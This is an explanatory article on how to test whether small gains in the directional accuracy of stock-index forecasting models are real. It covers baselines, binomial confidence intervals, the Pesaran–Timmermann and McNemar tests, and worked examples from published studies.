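# Testing whether small accuracy gains in stock-index forecasting are real

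## What a one-point accuracy gain means

Directional accuracy is the share of test days on which a forecasting model correctly predicts whether a stock index, such as the S&P 500, rises or falls. Researchers often rank models by this measure, and the best models tend to have similar scores. One may score 53% and another 54%, a gap of one percentage point. A gap of that size can come from a better model or from luck in a particular test. Determining which requires some simple statistics and a careful look at how the researchers got their numbers.

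### The design of a typical study

Stock-index forecasting models use daily closing prices, often with interest rates, volatility measures or indicators computed from past prices. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction* (Weinberg, 2025) labels each day +1 if the index closes above the previous day's close and −1 if it does not. The model predicts the next day's label from data available today. Its directional accuracy is the fraction of test days it predicts correctly.

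Researchers split the data by date, because a random split would let a model learn from Thursday's data and then "forecast" Wednesday. An algorithm fits the model's parameters on the earliest stretch, called the training period. The researcher then compares settings on the next stretch, the validation period, and picks the best. Published scores should come only from the last stretch, the test period. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) uses S&P 500 data from January 2006 to July 2025. About 3,840 days went to training, with the final tenth held out for validation, and the 966 days from September 2021 onward formed the test period.

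Studies differ in how they divide data between training and testing. Bielskis and Belovas (2026), in *Machine learning models and ensemble methods for stock index return forecasting*, retrain their models on a longer window after validation, before the final test. A literature review, *Analyzing the critical steps in deep learning-based stock forecasting*, lists the main alternative to a fixed split as the sliding window, in which the training data move forward in time along with the days to be forecast. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, uses a similar method, retraining before each of 800 test days on all earlier data.

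The result is a table with one row per model. Two kinds of model are common in these tables. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, keeping an internal memory that it learns to update. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging them or taking a majority vote. Some tables, such as those in Sitaula and Opitz and in Bielskis and Belovas, rank models by error size or trading profit instead of directional accuracy, and a ranking by one measure may not hold for another.

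An invented example will serve for the calculations. A researcher tests an LSTM and an ensemble on the same 500 days, roughly two years of trading:

| Model | Days right, out of 500 | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 265 | 53.0% |
| Ensemble | 270 | 54.0% |

The index rises on 267 of the 500 days (53.4%), so predicting a rise every day would score between the two models. The ensemble's one-point lead amounts to five days. If the market had gone the other way on three of the days when only the ensemble was right, the LSTM would lead by 268 to 267. Published results can be just as close. On S&P 500 data, Weinberg reports 52.92% for an LSTM and 53.85% for a Decision Transformer, another kind of neural network. In a test of 286 predictions, that difference amounts to fewer than three days.

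### Why daily direction is hard to predict

Most of a daily index return is noise. In round figures, a large index gains an average of 0.05% a day, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a day's departure from that average) of 1%. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of a rise on a given day is about 52%, and a forecaster needs something other than the average gain to be right more often than that.

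The size of moves is easier to forecast than their direction, because turbulent days cluster. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, describes returns as "unpredictable in level, predictable in scale". Predictable scale carries some information about direction, because a steady upward drift is larger relative to daily moves when the market is calm. But the effect is weak over a single day. With the round figures above, a forecast of a calm day (standard deviation 0.5%) raises the chance of a rise to 54%, while a forecast of a rough one (2%) lowers it to 51%. Both are above 50%, so the best guess is a rise either way. Christoffersen and Diebold (2003), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, conclude that the direction of returns is unlikely to be predictable over a day or a year, and more likely to be predictable at horizons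 in between.

Past direction does not help much either. Portnaya (2026), in *The Bounce Has No Direction*, examined daily returns from 1993 to 2026 on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Successive returns had a correlation of −0.081, far too large to be chance in a sample of that length. When Portnaya kept only the signs of the returns, the evidence of a link between successive days largely disappeared. Direction did tend to reverse at a lag of three days, but a rough calculation from the significance of that result and the length of the sample suggests that it would add little more than one percentage point of accuracy.

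How much accuracy a weak signal can buy follows from a simple model. Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, analyze forecasts that equal a fraction of the true return plus random noise, with true returns on a bell curve centered at zero. If *r* is the correlation between forecast and outcome, their model implies

directional accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

The square of *r* is the share of the variation in returns that the forecast explains, and Pfeffer and colleagues note that machine-learning models recover a few percent at most on new data. A share of 1% gives an accuracy of 53.2%, and a share of 0.1% gives 51.0%. By the same formula, raising true accuracy from 53% to 54% requires the explained share to grow from about 0.9% to about 1.6%, an increase of more than three quarters. A true one-point gain would therefore be a considerable advance in forecasting,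 but it would add only about five correct days in a 500-day test.

Careful comparisons find directional accuracy near 50%. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) tested nine neural-network designs on hourly data for 12 assets, four of them equity-index instruments. The designs' error sizes differed statistically significantly in 33 of 36 pairwise comparisons, but mean directional accuracy was 50.08%. *Sequential Structure in Intraday Futures Data* (Mesfin, 2026) predicted intraday moves in Nasdaq-100 futures with 50.59% accuracy using an LSTM and between 50.00% and 50.89% using three versions of boosted decision trees.

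Some studies report much higher accuracy, but some of those results are for an easier forecasting task. Chen reports 71.09% for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the same S&P 500 fund that Portnaya studied. However, Chen's models forecast whether the day's close will exceed the previous close, and they do so after the market has opened, when the overnight part of the move is already known from the opening price. A next-day forecast is made without that information, so the two kinds of accuracy should not be ranked together.

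### The vocabulary of testing, with a coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, gets 60 heads and suspects the coin is weighted. A statistical test measures the evidence against a null hypothesis, which is the assumption that there is no effect. Here, the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. When two forecasting models are compared, it is usually that both are equally accurate in the long run.

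The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In 100 flips, a fair coin gives at least 60 heads or at least 60 tails 5.7% of the time, so the p-value for 60 heads is 0.057. Researchers set a threshold in advance, called the significance level, which is most often 0.05. If the p-value is below it, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant. At the 0.05 level, 60 heads narrowly misses significance, while 61 heads would be significant, with p = 0.035.

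A test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, as when a fair coin happens to land heads 61 times in 100 tosses and the experimenter concludes that it is weighted. A false negative is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, an experiment with 100 tosses will fail to detect the bias about 86% of the time. The remaining 14% is the test's power, the probability that it detects the bias.

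A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, if the method's assumptions hold. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, a standard exact method gives a range from 49.7% to 69.7% for the coin's true rate of heads. This range barely includes the 50% rate of a fair coin, which is consistent with a p-value just above 0.05. The 95% describes how often the method works over many samples, and any single interval either contains the true rate or doesn't.

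Mesfin's shuffling test illustrates the definition of a p-value. One of the boosted-tree models scored 54.76% on the 2025 test days, the study's best result for a single year. Mesfin randomly shuffled the up and down labels, which destroys any real link between inputs and outcomes, then retrained and rescored the model. In 13.5% of 200 such shuffles, the model scored at least as well as it had on the real labels, giving a p-value of 0.135. Chance alone could therefore fairly easily produce a score almost five points above 50% on a test of that length.

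The probability that a result is due to chance depends partly on how common real effects are. A p-value does not account for this, although readers often treat it as that probability. In a bag of 1,000 coins, for example, 900 are fair and 100 land heads 55% of the time. An experimenter tosses each coin 100 times and sets aside every one with a p-value below 0.05. About 32 fair coins and 13 or 14 weighted ones are set aside, so about 70% of the "significant" coins are fair. That share would be lower if the bag had held more weighted coins. Real improvements in forecasting the daily direction of an index are probably rare, so a gain with a p-value of 0.04 has far more than a 4% chance of being spurious.

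The other common mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that two models are equal. The coin that lands heads 55% of the time is weighted, but most experiments of 100 tosses would fail to show it. Sitaula and Opitz compared an ensemble of ten LSTMs with the forecast that tomorrow's close will equal today's. The ensemble's typical error was 53.90 index points, against 53.16 for the simple forecast (p = 0.178). They concluded that their 966 test days gave too little statistical power to tell whether the two differed in accuracy, and did not call them equally accurate.

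### Where the uncertainty in a reported gain comes from

The most familiar source of variation is the choice of test days. A different 500 days would have had different news and a different number of correct forecasts. If a model's true accuracy is 53% and its successes on different days are independent, the number of days it forecasts correctly out of 500 has a standard deviation of about 11, or 2.2 percentage points. The ensemble's lead in the running example is five days, less than half of that standard deviation.

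Training adds randomness of its own. A neural network starts from random weights and processes its training data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Changing the seed produces a somewhat different model, even with the same method and data. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) measured this effect on image and text classification. One modification to an image classifier appeared to add 2.29 points in a single run but added an average of 1.82 over three seeds. Another appeared to add 0.32 but averaged 0.93. The single runs differed from the averages by about half a point, which matters a good deal when the claimed gain is one point, although these results don't come from market data.

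The best score among many models also proves little by itself, because some models can score well by chance. If 35 people each guessed 286 days by tossing a coin, the luckiest would score about 56% on average and the unluckiest about 44%. Weinberg's 35 individual models averaged 50.43% and ranged from 44.06% to 57.04%. The coin calculation is only a rough comparison because it treats the 35 as independent, and models that share data are not. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) guarded against picking out lucky results by fixing the analysis plan before opening the main test data. None of the 160 combinations of model, input format, forecast horizon and market had smaller errors than a forecast of no change.

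Markets also change, so a gain that was real in one period may be gone in the next. Yearly scores are too noisy to be good evidence of this. One of Mesfin's models scored 53.31% in 2023 and 45.60% in 2024, but with about 250 test days a year, chance alone produces a swing that large roughly one time in twelve. Chen's figures are stronger evidence. One type of boosted-tree model reached 55.60% on 528 test days from the 2013–2019 bull market and 65.30% on 269 days from 2020–2023, a difference that chance variation in the test days would seldom produce.

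A confidence interval reported with an accuracy usually covers only the first of these sources, the test days. Chen computed an interval of 54.94% to 62.08% for the same type of model over the last 800 days by resampling those days. The 65.30% lies outside that interval. Resampling the days of one test period cannot show how the model would perform in a different market, how its score would vary with another seed, or how many other models the researcher tried first.

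## Testing one model against the right baseline

Before comparing two models, a researcher should check that each one has some skill. This check requires a confidence interval, which shows how far a model's score may lie from its long-run accuracy, and a baseline, which is the score a forecaster could have achieved on the same days without any skill. For a stock index, the right baseline is usually above 50%, and sometimes far above it.

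### The interval around a score

Count each day as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with long-run accuracy *p* then has a daily mean of *p* and a daily variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent days add up, so the number of correct days out of *n* has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *n* turns it into a share and divides the variance by *n*². The square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true one:

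standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Nobody knows the true *p*, so researchers usually use the observed share instead. For the ensemble in the running example, which was right on 270 of 500 days, that gives √(0.54 × 0.46/500) = 0.0223, or 2.2 percentage points. Because *p*(1 − *p*) barely changes when *p* is between 45% and 55%, 50/√*n* percentage points is close enough for most index studies. It gives 3.2 points for a year of 250 days and 1.6 points for 1,000 days.

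The textbook 95% interval, known as the Wald interval, is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Its weakness is the substitution of the observed share for the true one. The Wilson interval avoids this by trying every possible value of *p* and keeping those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error worked out from the value on trial. This leads to a quadratic equation, whose solution for *x* correct days out of *n*, with *z* = 1.96 and *s* = *x*/*n*, is

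(*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*√*n*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*s*(1 − *s*) + *z*²/(4*n*)).

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. For the ensemble, its lower limit is the accuracy at which 270 or more correct days would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which 270 or fewer would occur that often.

| Method | 270 right out of 500 | 3 right out of 3 |
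|---|---|---|
| Wald | 49.6% to 58.4% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 49.6% to 58.3% | 43.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 49.5% to 58.4% | 29.2% to 100% |

With 500 days, the choice of method makes no practical difference. Each interval is almost nine points wide and includes 50%, the LSTM's 53.0% and the 53.4% of days on which the index rose. The choice matters a great deal when there are only three days. After three correct forecasts, the Wald interval implies that the model is never wrong, which so few forecasts cannot establish.

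Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the Wald interval is unreliable well beyond such extreme cases. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. They calculated that when the true rate is 50%, the Wald interval does so 95.3% of the time in samples of 17 but only 91.9% in samples of 40. More data can make it worse because the number of successes can only change in whole steps, which makes the interval's limits jump. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one. For larger samples, they recommend adding two successes and two failures before using the Wald formula. That turns 270 out of 500 into 272 out of 504 and gives 49.6% to 58.3%, the same as Wilson to one decimal place.

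Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reached much the same view in *Position*, a paper on testing language models. They simulated tests with 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The Wald interval was too narrow, containing the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, were also too narrow. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and note that the Python library SciPy computes both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

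The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. It does this by being wider than necessary, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". It is still a sensible choice for a few days with a near-perfect score, because the Wilson interval's coverage can fall to about 84% when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%.

Such tiny samples do appear in forecasting studies, often because a researcher has looked only at the days on which a model forecast the largest moves. Chen did this after using XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, to forecast the price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each price forecast implies a move of a certain size. The accuracies below are Chen's. The counts of correct days are derived from them, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

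| Smallest predicted move | Days | Days right | Accuracy | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all days) | 799 | 467 | 58.4% | 54.9% to 61.9% |
| 0.5% | 420 | 260 | 61.9% | 57.1% to 66.6% |
| 1.0% | 154 | 112 | 72.7% | 65.0% to 79.6% |
| 1.5% | 54 | 43 | 79.6% | 66.5% to 89.4% |
| 2.0% | 20 | 18 | 90.0% | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| 2.5% | 10 | 9 | 90.0% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 3.0% | 5 | 5 | 100% | 47.8% to 100% |
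| 3.5% | 3 | 3 | 100% | 29.2% to 100% |

Accuracy rises from 58% to 100% down the table, but the lower end of the interval stops rising at 20 days and then falls sharply. The rise over the first few rows is probably real, because 72.7% on 154 days would be unlikely if the long-run accuracy were 58%. The two scores of 100% add almost no evidence, since tossing a coin would get three out of three one time in eight. Chen prints the number of days beside every accuracy and treats the last few rows as descriptive, which is the right way to publish such a table.

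For the full 799 days, Chen's bootstrap interval is almost the same as the Clopper–Pearson interval. With only three days, all correct, the bootstrap would fail as badly as the Wald formula, because every resample would also contain three correct days.

### Why 50% is the wrong bar

The ensemble was right on 270 of 500 days, only three more than a rule that forecasts a rise every day and needs no model or data. A coin would be right on 250 days on average, so the ensemble beat that average by 20 days and the rule beat it by 17. A coin would get 270 or more about 4% of the time, so a one-sided test, which counts only results at least this good, gives the ensemble a p-value of 0.04. The same test gives the rule a p-value of 0.07.

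Stock indices rise on more than half of days because their average return is positive. Hong and Chung (2003), in *Are the Directions of Stock Price Changes Predictable?*, show that this depends on the threshold between "up" and "down". If "up" means a return above the long-run average instead of above zero, and returns are symmetric around that average, the chance of an "up" day is one half, and volatility forecasts no longer help predict direction. A researcher who wants a baseline near 50% can define the target this way. With the usual definition, the baseline has to be the base rate (the share of periods in which the price rises).

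The base rate grows with the forecast horizon because the average gain grows with the number of days, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With an average daily gain of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1%, the chance of a rise grows from about 52% over one day to about 71% over 128 days, if daily returns are independent and follow a bell curve.

A model can predict direction with high accuracy at long horizons and still do no better than always forecasting a rise. *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines LSTM and XGBoost to forecast returns for 14 US stocks. The model predicted the direction of returns over 365 trading days with 97.6% accuracy, but prices rose in 97.8% of those periods, so always forecasting a rise would have been slightly more accurate. The model was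 also less accurate than this baseline at the three shorter horizons, by 2.9 percentage points at 30 days, 8.0 at 90 days and 6.3 at 252 days. Mostafa and colleagues report all of these gaps and conclude that directional accuracy should not count as evidence of skill in their study.

Their 30-day results also show how two models can differ widely in accuracy even if neither has skill. The LSTM alone scored 40.1% and XGBoost alone 59.2%, a difference of 19 points. Prices rose in 59.9% of the 30-day periods and did not rise in the other 40.1%, which is exactly the LSTM's score. On 12 of the 14 stocks, the two models' accuracies also add up to 100.0%. Most likely, the LSTM forecast a fall every time on all 14 stocks and XGBoost forecast a rise every time on those 12, so their ranking would have been reversed in a falling market.

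Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, investigated a suspicious result from the same project. The project had adapted TimesFM, a large forecasting model already trained on other time series, to stock prices. An early version of the adapted model seemed to predict direction with 77.8% accuracy over about 45 test periods. If that means 35 correct out of 45, the Wilson interval runs from 64% to 87%, so the sample was too small to distinguish the model from a rule with 70% accuracy.

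Cheung then recreated the conditions on many more stocks, training on the rising market from 2014 and testing on 2024 to 2026. For stocks that the model had not seen in training, always forecasting a rise over 128 trading days was right 70.4% of the time, while the adapted model was right 62.6% of the time. The model was almost eight points worse than always forecasting a rise, though it would have looked successful against a 50% baseline.

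The main part of Cheung's study used three successive test periods and two groups of stocks, from the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500. Its main measure was excess accuracy, the model's accuracy minus that of always forecasting a rise in the same periods. For the version trained on all sectors together, this ranged from +6.1 points at a horizon of four days to −8.1 points at 128 days, both on Nasdaq-100 stocks. The confidence intervals included zero at every horizon. The study had few 128-day periods to test on, so it could have missed a small amount of skill at that horizon. The base rates are probably a little high, because Cheung used each index's current members, which leaves out many companies that had done badly. But this affects both the model and the rule of always forecasting a rise, since they are tested on the same periods.

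Always forecasting a rise is the simplest baseline for direction. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) uses two others. The majority-class baseline always predicts the more common direction, and the persistence baseline predicts that the latest direction will continue. An exchange rate has no dependable upward drift, so the more common direction has to come from the training data. Picking it from the test period would use the outcomes being predicted. For a stock index, "up" is a safe choice to make in advance, although it will do badly if the test period is a bear market.

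Persistence, which forecasts that each day will repeat the previous day's direction, is normally a weaker baseline for a daily index than always forecasting a rise. If successive days are independent and the index rises on 53.4% of them, persistence is right only 50.2% of the time (0.534² + 0.466²). In Chen's 800-day test, persistence scored 50.25% and always forecasting a rise scored 52.57%.

The exchange-rate study also reports balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on days when the price rose and its accuracy on the other days. Any rule that always makes the same forecast gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Always forecasting the direction of the trend therefore gives a model no advantage, but balanced accuracy does not show whether the model would beat that rule on ordinary accuracy.

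### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

The running example needs one more detail before a formal test is possible, which is how often the ensemble forecast each direction.

| | Index rose | Index fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble forecast "up" | 219 | 182 | 401 |
| Ensemble forecast "down" | 48 | 51 | 99 |
| Total | 267 | 233 | 500 |

The ensemble and the always-up rule disagree only on the 99 days when the ensemble forecast a fall. The ensemble was right on 51 of them and wrong on 48, which accounts for its three-day lead. Coin flips would be right on 51 or more of 99 days about 42% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the ensemble beats the rule.

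The ensemble's forecasts might still contain some information about direction. The index fell on 46.6% of all days, but on 51.5% of the days when the ensemble forecast "down". Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, devised a test for this kind of information. Its null hypothesis is that forecasts and outcomes are independent, so the index is just as likely to rise after an "up" forecast as after a "down" forecast.

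The calculation begins with the share of days on which the index rose, *y* = 267/500 = 0.534, and the share of "up" forecasts, *x* = 401/500 = 0.802. If the two are independent, both will be "up" on a share *yx* of days and both "down" on a share (1 − *y*)(1 − *x*). The accuracy to expect without skill is therefore

*P*₀ = *yx* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *x*) = 0.428 + 0.092 = 0.521.

The ensemble's actual accuracy, *P* = 0.540, is 1.9 points higher. To judge whether that is a lot, the test needs a standard error. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, restate it as the square root of a difference between two variances. One is the variance of the observed accuracy under the null hypothesis:

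*V*₁ = *P*₀(1 − *P*₀)/*n* = 0.000499.

The other allows for the fact that *P*₀ is itself an estimate, since *x* and *y* come from the same 500 days:

*V*₂ = [(2*y* − 1)²*x*(1 − *x*) + (2*x* − 1)²*y*(1 − *y*)]/*n* + 4*yx*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*)/*n*² = 0.000184.

The test statistic is the gap in accuracy divided by this standard error:

(*P* − *P*₀)/√(*V*₁ − *V*₂) = 0.0195/0.0178 = 1.10.

Under the null hypothesis and with a large sample, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.10 about 14% of the time, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.14. If the ensemble had made the same number of forecasts in each direction, it would have needed 276 correct days for a p-value below 0.05.

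Pesaran and Timmermann show that the statistic is almost equal to √*n* times the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, with "up" coded as 1 and "down" as 0. The correlation here is 0.049, and multiplying it by √500 gives 1.09. The Python library statsmodels leaves out the last, tiny term of *V*₂, so its result is identical to this approximation. Its default p-value is two-sided and would be 0.27 for the ensemble. Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test*, a guide for Excel users, treats the test as one-sided, which makes sense when the question is whether forecasts are better than chance. A researcher should choose a one-sided or two-sided test before seeing the result and report which one they used.

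If every forecast is "up", the standard error is zero and the test statistic is undefined. The test also assumes that outcomes are independent across days under the null hypothesis, and it tends to indicate skill too often when they are not. This assumption is fairly mild for the daily direction of an index, since Portnaya found little connection between the signs of successive returns. The assumption fails badly for forecasts of overlapping 30-day returns, because neighboring periods share most of their days.

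The Pesaran–Timmermann test compares each model with a forecaster that has no skill but predicts a rise equally often. In the running example, such a forecaster scores 53.4% if it predicts a rise every day, 50% if it does so on half of the days, and 46.6% if it never does. A model that often predicts a fall therefore has a lower baseline to beat, and its result can be significant even if it does not beat the always-up rule.

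Chen's three tree-based models show how much this can matter. Chen does not report the test, but gives each model's precision (the share of its "up" forecasts that were right) and recall (the share of rises it forecast). With these figures and the 420 rises in 799 days, we can reconstruct each model's forecasts and calculate the statistic.

| Model | Accuracy | "Up" forecasts | Expected accuracy without skill | Pesaran–Timmermann statistic | Lead over always-up |
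|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.20% | 328 | 49.5% | 6.7 | 69 days |
| XGBoost | 58.45% | 276 | 49.2% | 5.5 | 47 days |
| LightGBM | 52.82% | 167 | 48.5% | 3.0 | 2 days |

LightGBM, another method that combines decision trees, has a statistic of 3.0 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.001, which leaves little doubt that its forecasts contain information about direction. But it was right on only two more days than a rule that always forecasts a rise. It forecast a fall on 632 days, and 50.2% of those forecasts were correct. That is better than the 47.4% expected without skill, but barely above the 50% needed to beat the always-rise rule.

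All three models forecast far too many falls, probably because Chen had them predict the closing price and took the direction from that. Decision trees base their predictions on prices in the training data, so they forecast new highs poorly. When an index often reaches new highs, they will tend to predict a price below the current one, which counts as a fall.

Both comparisons are worth reporting. The Pesaran–Timmermann test can detect a signal that a different decision rule might use better, and comparing accuracy with always-up shows whether the forecasts already beat the simplest alternative.

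### When the inputs contain part of the answer

Even a model that passes both tests may be doing something very simple. Chen's models forecast after the market has opened, using five numbers: the opening and closing prices of the previous two days, and the current day's opening price. The test period is the 800 trading days up to March 15, 2024, and Chen fixed the models' settings in advance instead of tuning them on those days. This design does not leak future data into training.

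Logistic regression, which predicted direction without forecasting a price first, had the highest accuracy, at 71.09%. If it was right on 568 of 799 days, the Wilson interval is 67.9% to 74.1%, far above the always-up rule's 52.57%. Chance in the choice of test days cannot explain a lead that large.

The opening price helps predict whether the fund will close higher than yesterday, because it already includes the overnight part of the move from yesterday's close to today's. If the fund opens 1% higher, it will finish the day higher unless it loses that 1% during trading. The obvious baseline is therefore to forecast "up" if the fund opens above yesterday's close and "down" if it opens below. Chen's baselines are always forecasting "up", repeating yesterday's direction and guessing at random, and none of them uses the opening price.

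It is possible to estimate how well the missing baseline would do. Suppose that the overnight and daytime moves are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, and that the overnight part accounts for a share *q* of the variance of the whole day's move. The correlation between the overnight move and the whole move is then √*q*. The formula that links correlation to directional accuracy gives

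accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√*q*)/π.

If the overnight move accounts for a third of the variance, the estimated accuracy is 69.6%. *Asynchronous ADRs* (2016) reports measured standard deviations for the same fund from June 2004 to June 2014: 0.70% for overnight returns and 1.28% for whole-day returns. These put the overnight share of the variance at about 30% and the estimated accuracy at 68.4%. The overnight share would have to be about 38% for the estimate to reach logistic regression's 71.09%.

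So a rule that needs no training would probably have scored about 70% on Chen's test, within the margin of error of the best model. This estimate is rough because Chen's test covers later years, when the overnight share may have been different, and because real returns have more extreme days than a bell curve. If overnight moves tend to reverse during the day, the rule would do worse. Running the rule on Chen's 799 days would settle the matter and take a few lines of code. Until someone does, the 71.09% is not evidence that logistic regression learned anything beyond the sign of the overnight move.

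The tree-based models do much worse in this comparison. XGBoost (58.45%) and the random forest (61.20%) clearly beat the always-up rule and have very high Pesaran–Timmermann statistics, but they seem to be roughly ten points less accurate than reading the direction off the opening price. Chen's formal test, which compares the two models on the same days, cannot reveal this gap because both had the same information and used it poorly.

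The overnight move may also explain why XGBoost did better when it predicted larger moves. *Asynchronous ADRs* gives a daytime standard deviation of 1.02%. With that figure, a fund that opens 0.2% higher has about a 58% chance of closing above the previous day's close, and one that opens 1% higher has about an 84% chance. If XGBoost's forecasts of larger moves tended to follow large overnight moves, they would be more accurate for that reason alone.

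The problem is even clearer in Chen's results for other prices. Logistic regression predicted whether the day's high would exceed the previous day's high with 81.10% accuracy, and whether the low would exceed the previous day's low with 80.10%. A day's high can't be below its opening price, so whenever the fund opens above the previous day's high, the new high is already certain to exceed the old one.

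Chen discloses when the forecasts are made. In other studies too, the baseline should have access to the same information as the model. This matters most when much of the price movement happens before the forecast. *Asynchronous ADRs* studies US-traded securities linked to Asian markets, which do most of their trading while New York is closed. The overnight move is a larger share of the daily move for these securities than for the S&P 500 fund. If it made up half of the variance, predicting that the daily move would go in the same direction as the overnight move would be right 75% of the time.

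A researcher can avoid the problem by predicting the move from today's open to today's close. The overnight move is then just an input, so no part of the answer is known in advance. The natural baseline becomes the share of days on which the price rises between open and close.

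## Comparing two models on the same days

Counting the days on which one model was right and the other wrong is a better way to compare two models than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. In the running example, the 95% confidence intervals of the ensemble (49.6% to 58.4%) and the LSTM (48.6% to 57.4%) overlap. Many readers would conclude from this that the two models do not differ significantly, which happens to be correct here.

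### Why overlapping intervals are a poor guide

*A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists the overlap rule among common misreadings of confidence intervals. The rule counts two scores as significantly different only if their intervals don't overlap. Suppose two models are scored on separate sets of days, and each score has a standard error of *s*. Their 95% intervals extend 1.96*s* to either side, so the rule requires the scores to differ by more than 3.92*s*. But the errors in two independent scores partly cancel, and the standard error of the difference is √(*s*² + *s*²), or 1.41*s*. A difference of 1.96 × 1.41*s* = 2.77*s* is therefore significant at the 0.05 level, and the overlap rule requires a difference 41% larger than necessary.

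*Contrasting Diversity Values* reports a simulation of 10,000 comparisons between samples with equal means. The 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so the overlap rule gave a false positive in about one case in 200 instead of one in 20. The 84% intervals overlapped 95.4% of the time, which is close to what a test at the 0.05 level should give. The rule does work in one direction. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors.

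Using 84% intervals would still be wrong for two models that forecast the same days. Some days are easy for both models and others are hard for both, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and separate intervals give no information about the covariance. Calculating it requires knowing how often the models were right on the same days. The counts for the running example are as follows.

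| | Ensemble right | Ensemble wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM right | 230 | 35 | 265 |
| LSTM wrong | 40 | 195 | 235 |
| Total | 270 | 230 | 500 |

The two models were both right on 230 days and both wrong on 195, so those 425 days don't affect the difference between their scores. The ensemble's five-day lead comes from the other 75 days, called discordant days, when only one model was right. The ensemble was right on 40 of them and the other model on 35.

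Papers usually publish the totals in the margins, which do not show the number of discordant days. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) has a small example from another field. The language model Opus 5 was run twice on the same 18 flawed test items, and the count of one kind of verdict went from nine to eight. However, seven of the 18 verdicts changed, four in one direction and three in the other.

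### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results like these in 1947. If two models are equally accurate in the long run, each is equally likely to be the correct one on a discordant day. The 75 discordant days are then like 75 tosses of a fair coin, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 35.

Let *c* be the number of days that only the new model got right and *b* the number that only the old model got right. With *b* + *c* fair tosses, the difference *c* − *b* has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*). Squaring the ratio of the two gives McNemar's statistic:

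χ² = (*c* − *b*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 5²/75 = 0.33.

Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom when there are many discordant days. A value of 0.33 corresponds to a p-value of 0.56.

The chi-square distribution is continuous, but days come in whole numbers. A common adjustment, the continuity correction, reduces the lead by one day before squaring:

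χ² = (|*c* − *b*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*) = 4²/75 = 0.21,

which gives a p-value of 0.64. The exact form needs no approximation. It adds up the binomial probabilities of 40 or more heads in 75 tosses, which come to 0.322, and doubles the sum to allow for an equally large lead in the other direction. The result is again 0.64. If the ensemble and the LSTM were equally accurate, a gap of five days or more would therefore appear in almost two out of three tests with this many discordant days.

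Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a compromise, the mid-p value, which is the exact two-sided p-value minus the probability of the observed split. The table compares the four forms on the running example, on a split of 16 to 6 from a medical study in their paper, and on a split of 5 to 0.

| Form of the test | 40 to 35 | 16 to 6 | 5 to 0 |
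|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.564 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 0.644 | 0.055 | 0.074 |
| Exact | 0.644 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Mid-p | 0.567 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

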